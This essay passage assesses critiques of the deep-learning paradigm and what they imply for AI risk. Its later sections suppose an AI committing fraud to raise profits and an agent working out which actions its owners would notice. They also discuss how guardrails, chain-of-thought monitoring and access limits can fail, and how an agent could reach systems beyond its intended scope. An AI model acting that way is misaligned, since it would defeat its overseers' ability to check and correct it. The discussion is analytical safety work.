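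| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

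AXIOM had the highest average in six games and tied with the better rival in two. It came last in Cross and Drive, although the paper claims that it matched or beat its rivals in every game. Its lead in Gold and Hunt is far too large to be chance, but its lead in Impact is small compared with the variation between runs. AXIOM has at most 1.6 million parameters, while BBF has 6.5 million and DreamerV3 has 420 million. It updates its model quickly but spends 250 to 530 milliseconds planning each move, so it needs more time per step than BBF and less than DreamerV3.

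The last column shows that AXIOM scored higher in eight of the ten games without the information term, though several of the differences are small. This is awkward for active inference, because that term is what sets the theory apart from ordinary planning. VERSES explains that curiosity sometimes leads the system into situations where it loses points. The knowledge that AXIOM's designers built in is a better explanation for its speed. AXIOM starts with the assumption that the world consists of objects that move smoothly and occasionally affect each other, and VERSES designed the games to fit that description.

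All these figures come from VERSES, which has published the code and the games so others can check the results, but the paper includes no outside test. BBF and DreamerV3 improved with more play on the games where they had seemed to be guessing, so the results support a claim about how fast AXIOM learns, not about what the other systems can learn. The designers wrote AXIOM's basic assumptions by hand and left Atari games and Minecraft to future work. Dreamer 4, a gradient-trained system, has already learned to mine diamonds in Minecraft.

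### Scale, data and breadth

| System | What it searches for | Neural network at its core? | Gradient-trained part | Tasks so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic program search | A short program | No | None | Small puzzles |
| Bayesian Program Learning | A program that draws a character | No | None | Handwriting |
| Evolution strategies from scratch | A network's weights | Yes | None | Control tasks, predicting text on a small scale |
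| Evolution strategies for fine-tuning | Changes to a trained network | Yes | The starting model | Mathematics and reasoning tests |
| AlphaEvolve | A better program | Yes, to propose changes | The language model | Problems that software can score |
| AXIOM | A statistical model of objects | No | None | Ten simple games |

Evolution strategies have reached the largest scale. Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned a recurrent language model with 14 billion parameters, for which GRPO needed too much memory, and raised its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 13% to 30%. The network they evolved from scratch was much smaller, with six layers. Methods with no gradient-trained part have not been tested on a task as broad as answering questions on any subject, so it is an assumption, though a reasonable one, that they would fail at it.

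The methods that don't use neural networks need the least data. A program search needs a few example grids, Bayesian Program Learning needs one image of a new character, and AXIOM needs 10,000 steps of a game. Each starts with a lot of knowledge that people wrote down, such as the operations on a grid or the idea of a pen stroke or an object. Language models start with much less structure and get their knowledge from text, which is one reason they need trillions of tokens.

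That difference also explains why these methods are so hard to apply broadly. To move AXIOM from bouncing balls to email, someone would have to work out what the "objects" in an inbox are and how they affect each other. Wong and colleagues avoid this work by having a language model write the assumptions, and AlphaEvolve avoids it because Gemini has already learned many programming languages and techniques. VERSES plans to build a system that discovers its basic assumptions from data. If that system did so without gradients and then learned Minecraft from scratch, it would be much better evidence that gradient training can be replaced than winning at games built to suit the system.

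## In which public disputes did the two sides mean different parts of the paradigm?

Defenders of deep learning can cite AlphaEvolve because a gradient-trained language model proposes the code changes, while critics can cite it because an ordinary program tests them. In several public disputes about the paradigm, the two sides were likewise talking about different things. Specifying what each side meant resolves some of these disputes and narrows others.

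### What did 76% of researchers doubt?

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 experienced researchers. The panel also surveyed 475 AI researchers (Smith, 2025, *Report on the future of AI research*), and 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. AAAI (2025) took the answers as a sign of doubt about whether "current machine learning paradigms" are sufficient.

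News outlets including Live Science, The Decoder and Gizmodo reworded the result. The Decoder's headline was *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, and Gizmodo's was *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*.

| Version | What would be scaled | Strength of the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Survey question | "Current AI approaches" | Unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI |
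| AAAI's commentary | "Current machine learning paradigms" | Doubts about whether they are sufficient |
| Live Science | Large language models | "Unlikely" in the text, "dead end" in the headline |
| The Decoder | Existing AI systems in the text, language models in the headline | "Unlikely" in the text, "skeptical" in the headline |
| Gizmodo | Current approaches | "Will not be sufficient" in the text, "wrong path" in the headline |

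Respondents could have read "current AI approaches" as training language models on more text, or as every method then in use, including specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Anyone who doubts that scaling all current methods would produce AGI should also doubt it for language models alone, so Live Science's wording is a fair inference about respondents who read the question broadly. If respondents were thinking of chatbots, Live Science reported what they meant, and AAAI's phrase about machine learning paradigms was too broad. The published percentages don't show how many people read the question each way.

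Another answer suggests that many respondents were criticizing a broad part of the paradigm. According to The Decoder, more than 60% thought that a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least 50% symbolic. A diffusion model or a JEPA would not satisfy those researchers. But there is no agreed way to measure that percentage. If a language model writes a program and runs it to get an answer, the program could count as a minor part or as half of the system.

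The headlines also overstated the doubt. Someone can think that scaling is unlikely to yield AGI and still expect a scaled-up language model to be a large part of AGI once researchers add a missing piece. The phrase "dead end" rules out that view. The same Live Science headline also used the phrase "scientists agree", though nearly a quarter of respondents chose neither of the two sceptical answers.

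The sample has limits too. About 67% of respondents worked in academia and 53% were in North America. Respondents also chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on, and only 31% chose embodied AI (agents with physical bodies). If some skipped the AGI theme, the 76% is a share of fewer than 475 people.

Stuart Russell, who helped organize the report, told Live Science that the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". Some respondents noted that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had not appeared. Both observations concern language models, but Russell's own theory is that the fault lies in large feedforward circuits, a much wider class. OpenAI did release GPT-5 in August 2025, although Marcus judged that it "came late and fell short".

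Henry Kautz, who chaired the report's section on factuality, was talking about how good AI systems already are when he told Gizmodo that most people, including most AI researchers, underestimate the best ones because perceptions lag a year or two behind the technology. The survey question was about what scaling these systems would produce, so his comment doesn't contradict the majority's answer. The survey result contradicts only those who expect scaling to be enough. Demis Hassabis, who thinks AGI may need one or two more big ideas, is not clearly among them.

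### Which wall did Marcus mean?

Gary Marcus's best-known essay is *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), in the magazine Nautilus. The title covers every network with many layers, and most of his examples fit that scope, including the four described here, none of which involved a language model. Marcus recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and wrote that it had not replaced a single one. He described a Tesla that failed to recognize a person holding a stop sign, and an image classifier that mistook an apple for an iPod because of a label reading "iPod" in front of it. In a 2021 competition based on the dungeon game NetHack, a program that worked entirely by manipulating symbols beat the best deep learning entries by a score of 3 to 1.

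Marcus and a colleague gave GPT-3 a story in which someone accidentally added a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. The model continued the story with the person drinking the juice and dying.

The passage on scaling was also about language models. Researchers at OpenAI had found in 2020 that language models predict text better as they get more data, computing power and parameters. Marcus replied that predicting words is not understanding, and that scaling laws are only observations that might stop holding. He cited work at DeepMind and Google in which making very large language models larger improved their fluency but did little or nothing for measures such as truthfulness. He concluded that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning". This goes beyond his evidence, because a limit found in language models might come from training on text or from the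 transformer.

*The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) describes the reaction to Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. LeCun, then at Meta, replied that AI was not "hitting a wall", and that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." As late as June 2024, Elon Musk shared a meme mocking the idea. LeCun's joke changed the subject from deep learning to AI in general, and from the rate of progress to whether cars crash. Altman's remark did not address whether Marcus was right.

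Marcus now describes the essay more narrowly. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, written in early 2025, he said a key claim was that the "pure scaling of LLMs", meaning more data and computing power for existing designs, would not lead to AGI. He told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't get us there. In May 2026, he wrote on X that many people misremember it (Marcus, 2026). He said it argued against relying on the pure scaling of language models and in favour of adding symbolic tools, and was not about AI's upper limits.

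This account is partly accurate. The two paragraphs that Marcus quotes as central do concern scaling and word prediction, and he recommended combining deep learning with symbols, not abandoning it. But the phrase "pure scaling of LLMs" doesn't appear in the essay, and a reader would reasonably conclude from the title and the examples about cars and radiology that he was criticizing deep learning as a whole. An editor may have written the title, but Marcus himself later made the same broad criticism in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*.

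How well the essay has held up depends on which target is meant. In that follow-up, Marcus scored his warning about self-driving cars as "pending/still true" because companies had spent over $100 billion without a commercial rollout. Waymo's cars have now driven more than 200 million miles on real roads. This is evidence against the claim that deep learning is hitting a wall, but irrelevant to a claim about language models.

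Marcus also wrote in 2022 that returns were perhaps already diminishing, and GPT-4 arrived a year later. He grants that GPT-4 was "one more huge advance", and that he didn't anticipate how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports from web sources, might work. GPT-6 Astra's large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 is further evidence that progress didn't stall early. None of this refutes the claim about pure scaling, because developers changed their methods over the same period.

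Defenders of scaling also changed what they were defending. In December 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged that scaling laws are not physical laws and pointed to test-time compute, which gives a model more time to reason before it answers, as the next thing to scale. "Scaling" had meant larger models and more training data, and it now also covered computation spent on each answer. Someone who says that scaling still works because reasoning models are better is therefore defending a different claim from the one Marcus attacked in 2022. Marcus treats the need for a new technique as vindication, and he has a case on the narrow claim about scaling. But reasoning models are still gradient-trained networks, so their success doesn't support the claim in his title.

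The word "neurosymbolic", which describes hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods, has a similar problem. Marcus counts Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code as a hybrid because it uses code interpreters and a harness written in ordinary code. He applied the same standard in 2022, when he counted AlphaGo because it searches over moves. By this standard, though, almost any useful product built around a network is a hybrid. Claude Code supports his advice to give networks symbolic tools, but not the stronger view that the network itself needs symbolic machinery.

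Some opponents did contradict the narrow claim. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" But he also listed making models safer and more efficient among the remaining tasks, so he did not mean size alone.

### Olympiad problems against dirty dishes

In a debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder, the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind defended language models as deep networks that predict the next token. He compared them to evolution, in which a simple rule, such as maximizing offspring, produces great complexity at scale. As evidence, he cited models that solve Mathematical Olympiad problems absent from their training data, and studies that found the networks had developed arithmetic circuits nobody had programmed. He saw no sign of saturation and expected more data and computing power to bring further gains.

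LeCun was criticizing the prediction of discrete tokens as a way of understanding the physical world. He repeated his argument that a model can't list every possible future of a scene as it can list words. He added that attempts to apply next-token methods to video pixels had failed for 20 years, and that no robot can clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher.

Most of this evidence doesn't address the other side's claims. An Olympiad solution refutes the claim that next-token training can only reproduce memorized text, but LeCun accepts that language models are useful and have superhuman knowledge in text form. The lack of a robot that can fill a dishwasher doesn't refute Brown's claim that the curve is still rising, since the curve could rise for mathematics and stay flat for housework. It is also weak evidence against language models in particular, because robots without language models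 can't do the job either.

LeCun's objection shifts from predicting discrete tokens to predicting raw pixels, but a failure of pixel prediction doesn't show that predicting words can't work. According to Founding Fuel's *Are LLMs Just Clever Parrots?*, he made both points at Nvidia's GTC conference in 2025, and also predicted there that today's language models would be "largely obsolete within five years". That could happen because something better appears, even if language models could have reached the same level with more resources.

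His comparison with a child could also support an objection to gradient training. In the debate he treated a language model's training text and what a four-year-old has seen as roughly equal amounts of data. If the amounts are equal, the child's advantage must come from what the data contains or from how the child learns. The comparison can't show whether the fault is in text or in gradient training, and a fault in gradient training would affect a JEPA too.

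Brown and LeCun still disagree on one point. Brown expects the present method to keep improving with scale, while LeCun thinks it can't lead to human-like intelligence because it will never provide an understanding of the physical world. They could both be right only if Brown's claim doesn't cover physical tasks, or if he allows for models that also learn from images and action. In the second case, he would be defending something other than the text predictor he described.

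### Problems that fit on paper

In July 2026, LeCun had an exchange with Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, about whether AI has already passed AGI for problems that can be solved on paper. That question is about a range of tasks, whereas most critiques of the paradigm are about a property of the system. The answer could be yes for problems on paper and no for AGI in general, because a system could match people at every written problem and still be unable to load a dishwasher. LeCun's wider position is compatible with this, since he said in Seoul that language models suit code and mathematics.

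Many tasks can still be done on paper, including proofs, contracts, timetables and the thirty errands. If a standard language model matched people on all of them, that would refute the claim that autoregressive models, transformers or gradient-trained networks cannot plan. It would also refute what critics of text-only training claim about abstract reasoning, but not what they claim about the physical world.

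The answer also depends on the conditions. A model with a code interpreter can run programs, which a person with a pencil can't, and Marcus would call that model a hybrid. "Passed" could mean doing better than a typical adult or than the best specialist in each subject. Even with those details settled, whether solving problems on paper counts as "general" intelligence would depend on the definition. ARC Prize made a similar distinction between its games and the real world when it declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI.

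### Three doubters and their remedies

In September 2025, Richard Sutton criticized language models on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. "Having a goal is the essence of intelligence," he said, as quoted by Founding Fuel. Marcus was delighted, because advocates of scaling often cite Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which praises general methods that keep improving as computing power grows. In *Game over for pure LLMs*, Marcus wrote that "Sutton sounds exactly like me". He later reported that Sutton had thanked him for his critiques and agreed with them.

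Sutton's criticism of language models doesn't necessarily mean he had changed his mind. *The Bitter Lesson* recommends methods that can make use of more computation, and he doubts that learning from human writing is the best of them. He can believe in scale and still reject language models, just as LeCun can believe in deep learning and reject them.

Marcus acknowledges that he and Sutton agree more about the problems than about the solutions. The table sets out the three positions.

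| | Marcus | LeCun | Sutton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would scaling language models be enough? | No | No | No |
| Does AI need a world model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main fault of language models | Unreliable reasoning and no stable model of the world | They predict tokens, not the consequences of actions | They have no goals and don't learn from experience |
| Main remedy | Symbolic methods and built-in constraints, combined with networks | Networks that predict abstract representations | Reinforcement learning |

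In a response to a Wall Street Journal profile, Marcus accuses LeCun of presenting other people's ideas as his own and of changing position on language models. Marcus says that LeCun dismissed his early criticisms of GPT-2 and GPT-3 as a "rearguard action" and was still promoting Meta's language models as "amazing work" in November 2022. According to Marcus, LeCun turned against language models a few weeks later, after Meta's Galactica flopped and ChatGPT succeeded.

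The quotations show a clear change of tone, but they don't show that LeCun reversed his view on AGI, because someone can admire a language model without believing that a larger one would reach human level. His mockery of *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* doesn't contradict his later criticism of scaling either, if he took the title literally. An earlier statement by LeCun that scaling language models would be enough would prove Marcus's charge. Marcus published his doubts about language models in 2019 and about scaling in 2022, and clarifying what each man was criticizing doesn't change who was first. Marcus also traces the idea of a world model back to the 1950s, so neither man can claim to have invented it.

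To show that LeCun was not alone, Marcus cites the AAAI survey as evidence that most researchers doubt language models can reach AGI. He leaves out the survey's word "scaling" and replaces its broader phrase "current AI approaches" with language models. Elsewhere he moves from the narrower term to a broader one, writing that language models "have their place" but that anyone who expects "the current paradigm" to be close to AGI is delusional. Language models are one kind of network, but "the current paradigm" could cover nearly all of modern AI. He also lists Hassabis among those who now see the problem, although Hassabis hasn't ruled out existing techniques.

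Marcus and LeCun still disagree about built-in symbols, however carefully each states his target. Marcus wants innate constraints, while LeCun co-wrote a 2015 *Nature* paper with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that, according to Marcus's essay, ended by calling for symbol manipulation to be replaced. Their positions are closer if "hybrid" is defined broadly, since LeCun's planner also runs an ordinary search program over a network's predictions. But LeCun wants the system to learn its representations, and Marcus wants people to supply some of the structure.

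Marcus's dispute with Sutton is more fundamental. Marcus reads *The Bitter Lesson* as saying that progress has always come from scaling and never from hand engineering, which he considers overstated. If AI needs innate constraints that people design, Sutton's essay is wrong on its main point, but if a general learner can acquire the same structure from experience, Marcus's remedy is unnecessary. Marcus allows that either of them may be right, and thinks it quite likely that AI needs some of both.

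## If a critique is right, how much does it reduce the risk from AI?

Marcus, LeCun and Sutton all doubt that larger language models will reach human-level AI, and some people treat doubts like theirs as a reason not to worry about AI. These people argue that the current paradigm won't produce agents that can act in the world as broadly and competently as humans, and that only such agents could do catastrophic harm. They conclude that the risk is low, or at least a long way off.

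The conclusion needs a third premise, that nothing else will produce such agents soon. Critics of the paradigm are badly placed to supply it, because many of them are working on a replacement. Let *p* be the chance that current methods produce dangerous general agents within ten years, and *s* the chance that a replacement does so if current methods fail. Then

$$P(\text{dangerous agents within ten years})=p+(1-p)\,s$$

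Suppose a critique persuades someone to lower *p* from 50% to zero. If *s* is 5%, the total falls from about 53% to 5%, so the critique has removed most of the risk. If *s* is 50%, the total falls only from 75% to 50%.

### How long might a replacement take?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests estimating *s* by picturing the history of AI as a family tree and asking how far back AGI and today's chatbots would have their most recent common ancestor. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one. LeCun objects to language models but not to deep learning, so he is waiting for an advance about as big as the transformer, which appeared in 2017. A critic of deep learning itself is waiting for one as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

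He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. Suppose today is a random moment in the wait between two advances, and *a* years have passed since the last one. The share of the wait that is already over is then equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. More than *x* years remain only if that share is below *a*/(*a* + *x*), so

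$$P(\text{wait}>x)=\frac{a}{a+x}$$

The chance reaches one half when *x* equals *a*, so the typical wait is 9 years for a successor to the transformer and 16 years for a successor to deep learning. The chance reaches 25% after *a*/3 years, which is 3 years for the transformer and about 5 for deep learning. Alexander works out these two cases, and the table adds two more of his dates.

| What needs a successor | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within ten years |
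|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

The broader the target of a critique, the longer the expected wait for a successor. But the estimate depends heavily on the start date chosen. For gradient-trained networks in general, counting from 2010 gives a 38% chance of a successor within ten years, and counting from 1967 gives 14%.

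The rule also uses only one number, the time since the last advance, and no information about the field. It assumes that today is a random moment in the wait, although people are asking the question now because chatbots have recently succeeded. The rule can do badly even on Alexander's own dates. In 1976, nine years after the 1967 advance, it would have given a 53% chance of a comparable advance within ten years. On his list, the next one took another 34 years.

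Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the rule suggests, because AI has far more researchers than it used to. More researchers will shorten the wait only if they look for alternatives, and two critics doubt that they do. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports LeCun's view that large AI companies all stay with the dominant approach for fear of falling behind. Stuart Russell is surprised by how little variety there is, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview.

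The most doubtful assumption is that one advance will be enough. Suppose AGI needs two, and advances arrive at a constant average rate that leaves the chance of at least one in ten years unchanged. The chance of two or more in that time is about 17% for advances as big as the transformer and 9% for advances as big as deep learning.

A new idea also takes time to become useful. Alexander replies that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that the computing power now exists. But LeCun published the plan for his architecture in 2022, and in 2025 V-JEPA 2 still had trouble grasping a box, for reasons other than a shortage of chips.

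Alexander finally argues, without using the rule, that new paradigms have historically let scaling continue after old ones stopped improving with more computing power. If language models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try existing proposals, after which progress resumes at its old rate. This could happen, but only if one of those proposals works almost immediately. None of the alternatives tested so far has come close to handling as wide a range of tasks as a chatbot.

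His figures are therefore too weak to show that a successor is likely by any particular date. But anyone who thinks *s* is close to zero would need to justify that, since even the estimates for two advances are too high to ignore if the outcome could be catastrophic.

### Byrnes: the successor may be worse

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, believes that language models will fall short of AGI but is still very worried about the risk from AI. Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, complained that people keep treating "AI may kill everyone" and "that AI will be a language model" as one claim. His example is Sarah Constantin's essay *Why I am not an AI doomer*, which he thinks needed a different title. Constantin agrees that AGI is possible, that by default it would kill everyone, and that making it safe would be very hard. She denies only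 that it will come soon by scaling language models.

He doesn't claim to know when the successor will arrive. He argues that ten or twenty years is long enough for researchers to invent, refine and scale up techniques that barely exist today, so nobody can be very confident that it won't arrive in that time.

In June 2026 he said he regretted the word "plateau", because it suggests that language models will stop improving. He pointed out that each new version of the chess engine Stockfish easily beats the last, yet no chess engine is going to take over the world. He now says that language models may or may not keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others, and that the missing abilities are essential for AI that would radically change the world. This makes his position harder to test, because a new benchmark record counts against it only if the benchmark measures one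 of the missing abilities.

In an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, he explained why he expects the successor to be more dangerous. He thinks language models get their abilities mostly by imitating what people in the training text did in similar situations. He expects the next kind of AI systems to rely on reinforcement learning and planning, as he thinks the brain does, and to be "quite different in their disposition".

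Suppose an AI has to raise a company's profits. An AI that imitates people will tend to suggest what managers usually suggest, such as cutting costs or advertising more. An AI that plans will search for whatever actions it predicts will raise profits, including fraud. It will avoid fraud only if its objective counts fraud as bad or if it expects to be caught. When pressed for a number, Byrnes put the chance of disaster at 90%, but stressed that any such figure is uncertain.

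Outsiders can't check most of Byrnes's reasons for doubting language models, because he keeps them private for fear that publishing them would help people build dangerous AI sooner. The contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning is also less sharp than it was in 2023, since developers now train chatbots with a great deal of reinforcement learning, though Byrnes still regards imitation as the main source of their abilities. His theory faces the further difficulty that most people aren't ruthless, even though it holds that the brain learns by reinforcement. He accepts this, and his research tries to find out how the brain avoids ruthlessness. He claims that nobody yet knows how to build such a system safely, not that nobody can.

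The best policy also depends on which part of the paradigm is at fault. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Byrnes thought a pause on the largest training runs would probably be good if scaled-up language models were the danger, but probably counterproductive otherwise, because researchers who couldn't scale would put more effort into better algorithms. He estimates that a human brain does less computation per second than one good graphics chip, so a successor to language models might need no more computing power than GPT-4 did, and a limit on computing power might not affect it.

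### LeCun: safe by design

LeCun's doubts about language models are close to Byrnes's, but he concludes that the danger is distant and manageable. He spoke in Paris in September 2026, shortly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing development of the most advanced models. Alliancy reports that LeCun thinks only an AI that surpasses people could bring the dangers Amodei describes, such as AI-run bioterrorism. He considers language models far too limited for that. He expects such an AI to emerge eventually, but not within three years.

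LeCun's timeline offers limited reassurance about the risk from AI. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he says that within five years researchers might at best be convinced that they are on a good path to human-level AI. Even so, a dangerous system could exist within ten years. His confidence about the longer term therefore has to rest on the AI design he proposes.

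LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, the slides for the Brown lecture, adds guardrails to the kind of planning that V-JEPA 2-AC does. The agent picks the actions *a* with the lowest total of a task cost *C* for the final predicted state ŝ_T and guardrail costs *G* for the predicted states along the way:

$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a}\left[C(\hat s_T)+\sum_{t}G(\hat s_t)\right]$$

Suppose a robot has to carry hot soup to a table. The short route has a task cost of 2 but passes close to a child, which adds a guardrail cost of 10. The long route has a task cost of 5 and passes nobody. The totals are 12 and 5, so the robot takes the long route.

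LeCun calls such systems safe "by design", while developers of language models have to rely on fine-tuning (quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). The contrast has some merit, because fine-tuning makes harmful behaviour less likely without stating a rule, while a guardrail is an explicit test that the agent applies to every plan before acting. Engineers could also tighten a guardrail without retraining the world model.

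But the guarantee depends on the costs and the predictions. If furniture blocks the long route and raises its cost to 15, the robot will walk past the child, because 12 is now the lower total. Engineers could forbid every route with any predicted risk, but then the robot might never move. The predictions can also be wrong. H-JEPA's first encoder for real robot videos learned to represent the room and ignore the robot's arm. If an encoder left out the child in the same way, the guardrail would not protect the child, because it works only from what the representation contains.

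Search makes this worse. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts a very good result for one plan in 500. A planner that considers a single plan will rarely meet such an error, but one that considers 1,000 independent plans has about an 86% chance of including at least one. It will then tend to choose a plan with this error because the predicted result is so good.

Somebody also has to write the guardrails, and some are hard to specify. Distance from a child is easy to measure, but honesty is much harder, and so is fairness to a competitor, which matters if AMI's world models ever plan product launches. Byrnes has argued that LeCun's 2022 proposal doesn't solve this kind of alignment problem, how to make an AI want what people want it to want. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to him, suggests changes to the architecture that might address his objections,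 so it doesn't treat the original design as sufficient either.

LeCun told his audience at Brown that agents which can't predict the consequences of their actions "might be dangerous". That is a good reason to want a world model in an agent that could delete files by accident. But being able to predict consequences would also help an agent with a bad objective, which could, for example, work out which actions its owners would notice. Alliancy's reporter ends the article by suggesting that LeCun's world models are the ones to worry about.

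LeCun also rejects the idea that AI is intrinsically dangerous. New Savanna's *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026) quotes him telling The New York Times, "I have never believed in this." The two researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him had warned that AI could threaten humanity. In Paris he said that Amodei's warnings were partly a way of looking ethical. Even if he is right about the motive, that is not evidence for or against the warnings.

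### Russell and Sublime: two more conclusions

Russell thinks AGI is still several major breakthroughs away because the field has spent more than a decade training circuits. He also warns that "whoever gets AGI first, everyone loses", because nobody knows how to control systems more intelligent than people (Stellar Moments reports both views). These views are compatible because the breakthroughs could take a long time or come in quick succession. If they came quickly, companies would have little time afterwards to work out how to control the resulting systems.

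Russell thinks the fault that limits current systems also helps make them unsafe. In a written statement published by the office of US Senator Chuck Schumer, Russell recalls that AI researchers used to build systems from parts they understood mathematically, so they could largely predict how a system would behave. Deep learning replaced this approach with training a huge circuit from end to end. A successor built from understandable parts could be both more capable and easier to control, but the most capable successor may not be built that way.

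He also worries about the race between AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports his view that the heads of the main companies would like to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would take their place and investors would remove them. Those pressures would apply to any paradigm, so if a new method turned out to be much better, the companies would have the same reasons to rush it out.

Sublime, the computer scientist who argued that neural networks are a poor basis for AGI, is one of the few critics who also expect deep learning to remain the dominant AI technology for decades. If both claims are right, AGI is decades away, and he concludes that the danger lies in the shortcomings, misuse and weak regulation of current systems. The argument is valid, but his support for the second claim is weak. He points out that all the recent breakthroughs belong to one family of methods, but that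 doesn't show how long the family will stay dominant. By Alexander's rule, deep learning has about a 44% chance of lasting another twenty years without an equally big advance.

Sublime also calls it "absolutely impossible" for an AI to escape by connecting to systems it was never meant to use, because its input and output layers are fixed. This is wrong, because a model with fixed layers can still write commands for a computer. Liron Shapira says he told a coding agent to go to a server, download something and move it, and it did. An agent's reach depends on the tools, passwords and network access that people give it or that it manages to obtain.

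### Which safety methods would survive a change of paradigm?

If a successor might arrive quickly, it matters how much of today's safety work would carry over. The table gives a rough judgement for four of the alternatives.

| Safety method | Diffusion language model | Latent reasoning | JEPA with a planner | Program search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning as text | Mostly survives | Largely lost | Lost | Replaced by reading the program |
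| Learning human habits from text and feedback | Survives | Survives | Mostly lost | Lost |
| Reading internal vectors | Needs new tools | Needed more | Needs new tools | Not needed |
| Testing behaviour before release | Survives | Survives | Survives, with new tests | Survives |
| Restricting access and approving actions | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Reading a chain of thought is the most fragile of these methods. If a language model that manages a company's accounts writes "move the money before the audit", a person or another program can stop it. With latent reasoning, the model would not write that sentence, and overseers would have to interpret its vectors instead. Coconut behaved almost the same when researchers altered its vectors, so even a perfect reading of them might not explain its answers.

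Written reasoning can also become harder to read without any change of architecture. GPT-6 Astra, for example, took notes in its own shorthand while playing the ARC games. Diffusion models raise a smaller problem because they can replace tokens they have already written. They may erase a revealing phrase before they finish, so developers would have to save the draft from every pass.

A JEPA has no words to read, but people can inspect the actions its planner is considering and their predicted results. A decoder like PAN 2's could show overseers what the JEPA expects to happen, though it could leave out whatever the representation leaves out.

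The methods that learn good behaviour from people are the next most vulnerable. A chatbot is first trained on a vast record of how people talk, apologize and refuse, and human feedback then selects among the habits it has learned. A robot trained on video has seen people behave well and badly, but nothing in its objective makes it copy the good behaviour. In his 2023 post, Byrnes suspected that much of the safety discussion about language models would not apply to some later systems. He expected older worries about agents to matter more, such as a system learning a different goal from the one its designers intended.

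Probing internal vectors should transfer better, because any network has them. It worked on the Manhattan taxi model, which was not trained on English text. Scaling it to a general agent is difficult because, unlike a map of Manhattan, most of what the agent represents has no known correct answer.

Tests and access controls depend least on the paradigm because they don't require knowledge of how the system works inside. But testing before release assumes that the system stays roughly the same afterwards, and an agent of the kind Sutton wants would never stop learning. Russell proposes legal "red lines" that would ban behaviours such as unauthorized self-replication and require developers to prove before release that their systems won't cross them. The lines would apply to any architecture, but the proofs would need new methods for each one.

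### Could language models speed up the search?

Alexander expects research to accelerate once AI systems contribute to it. If he is right, even a correct critique of language models could mean only a short delay in the risk from AI, because the flawed systems would help build their successor.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In February, Liron Shapira, a lifelong software engineer, said that he hardly looks at his own code any more, and that an agent finishes in half an hour what would once have taken him a focused weekend. The same month, Russell cited independent studies suggesting that such gains may disappear once programmers have checked the code and fixed its errors (Stellar Moments). By May, METR's tests put the best model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, though tasks with a clear finish are easier than open research problems.

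Byrnes told Shapira that language models struggle more the further they get from anything people have done or written down. Inventing a paradigm is the kind of research furthest from existing work. AlphaEvolve's new matrix multiplication methods are a partial counterexample, but finding them depended on a program that could score each attempt.

New network designs are harder to evaluate. Multi-token prediction helped Gloeckle and colleagues' larger models but not their smallest, so an automated search that tested ideas on small models would have rejected it. A company might need an expensive training run to judge a new paradigm properly, and faster programming doesn't make that run cheaper.

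Help with half the work can still shorten the wait. If a share *f* of research gets *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}$$

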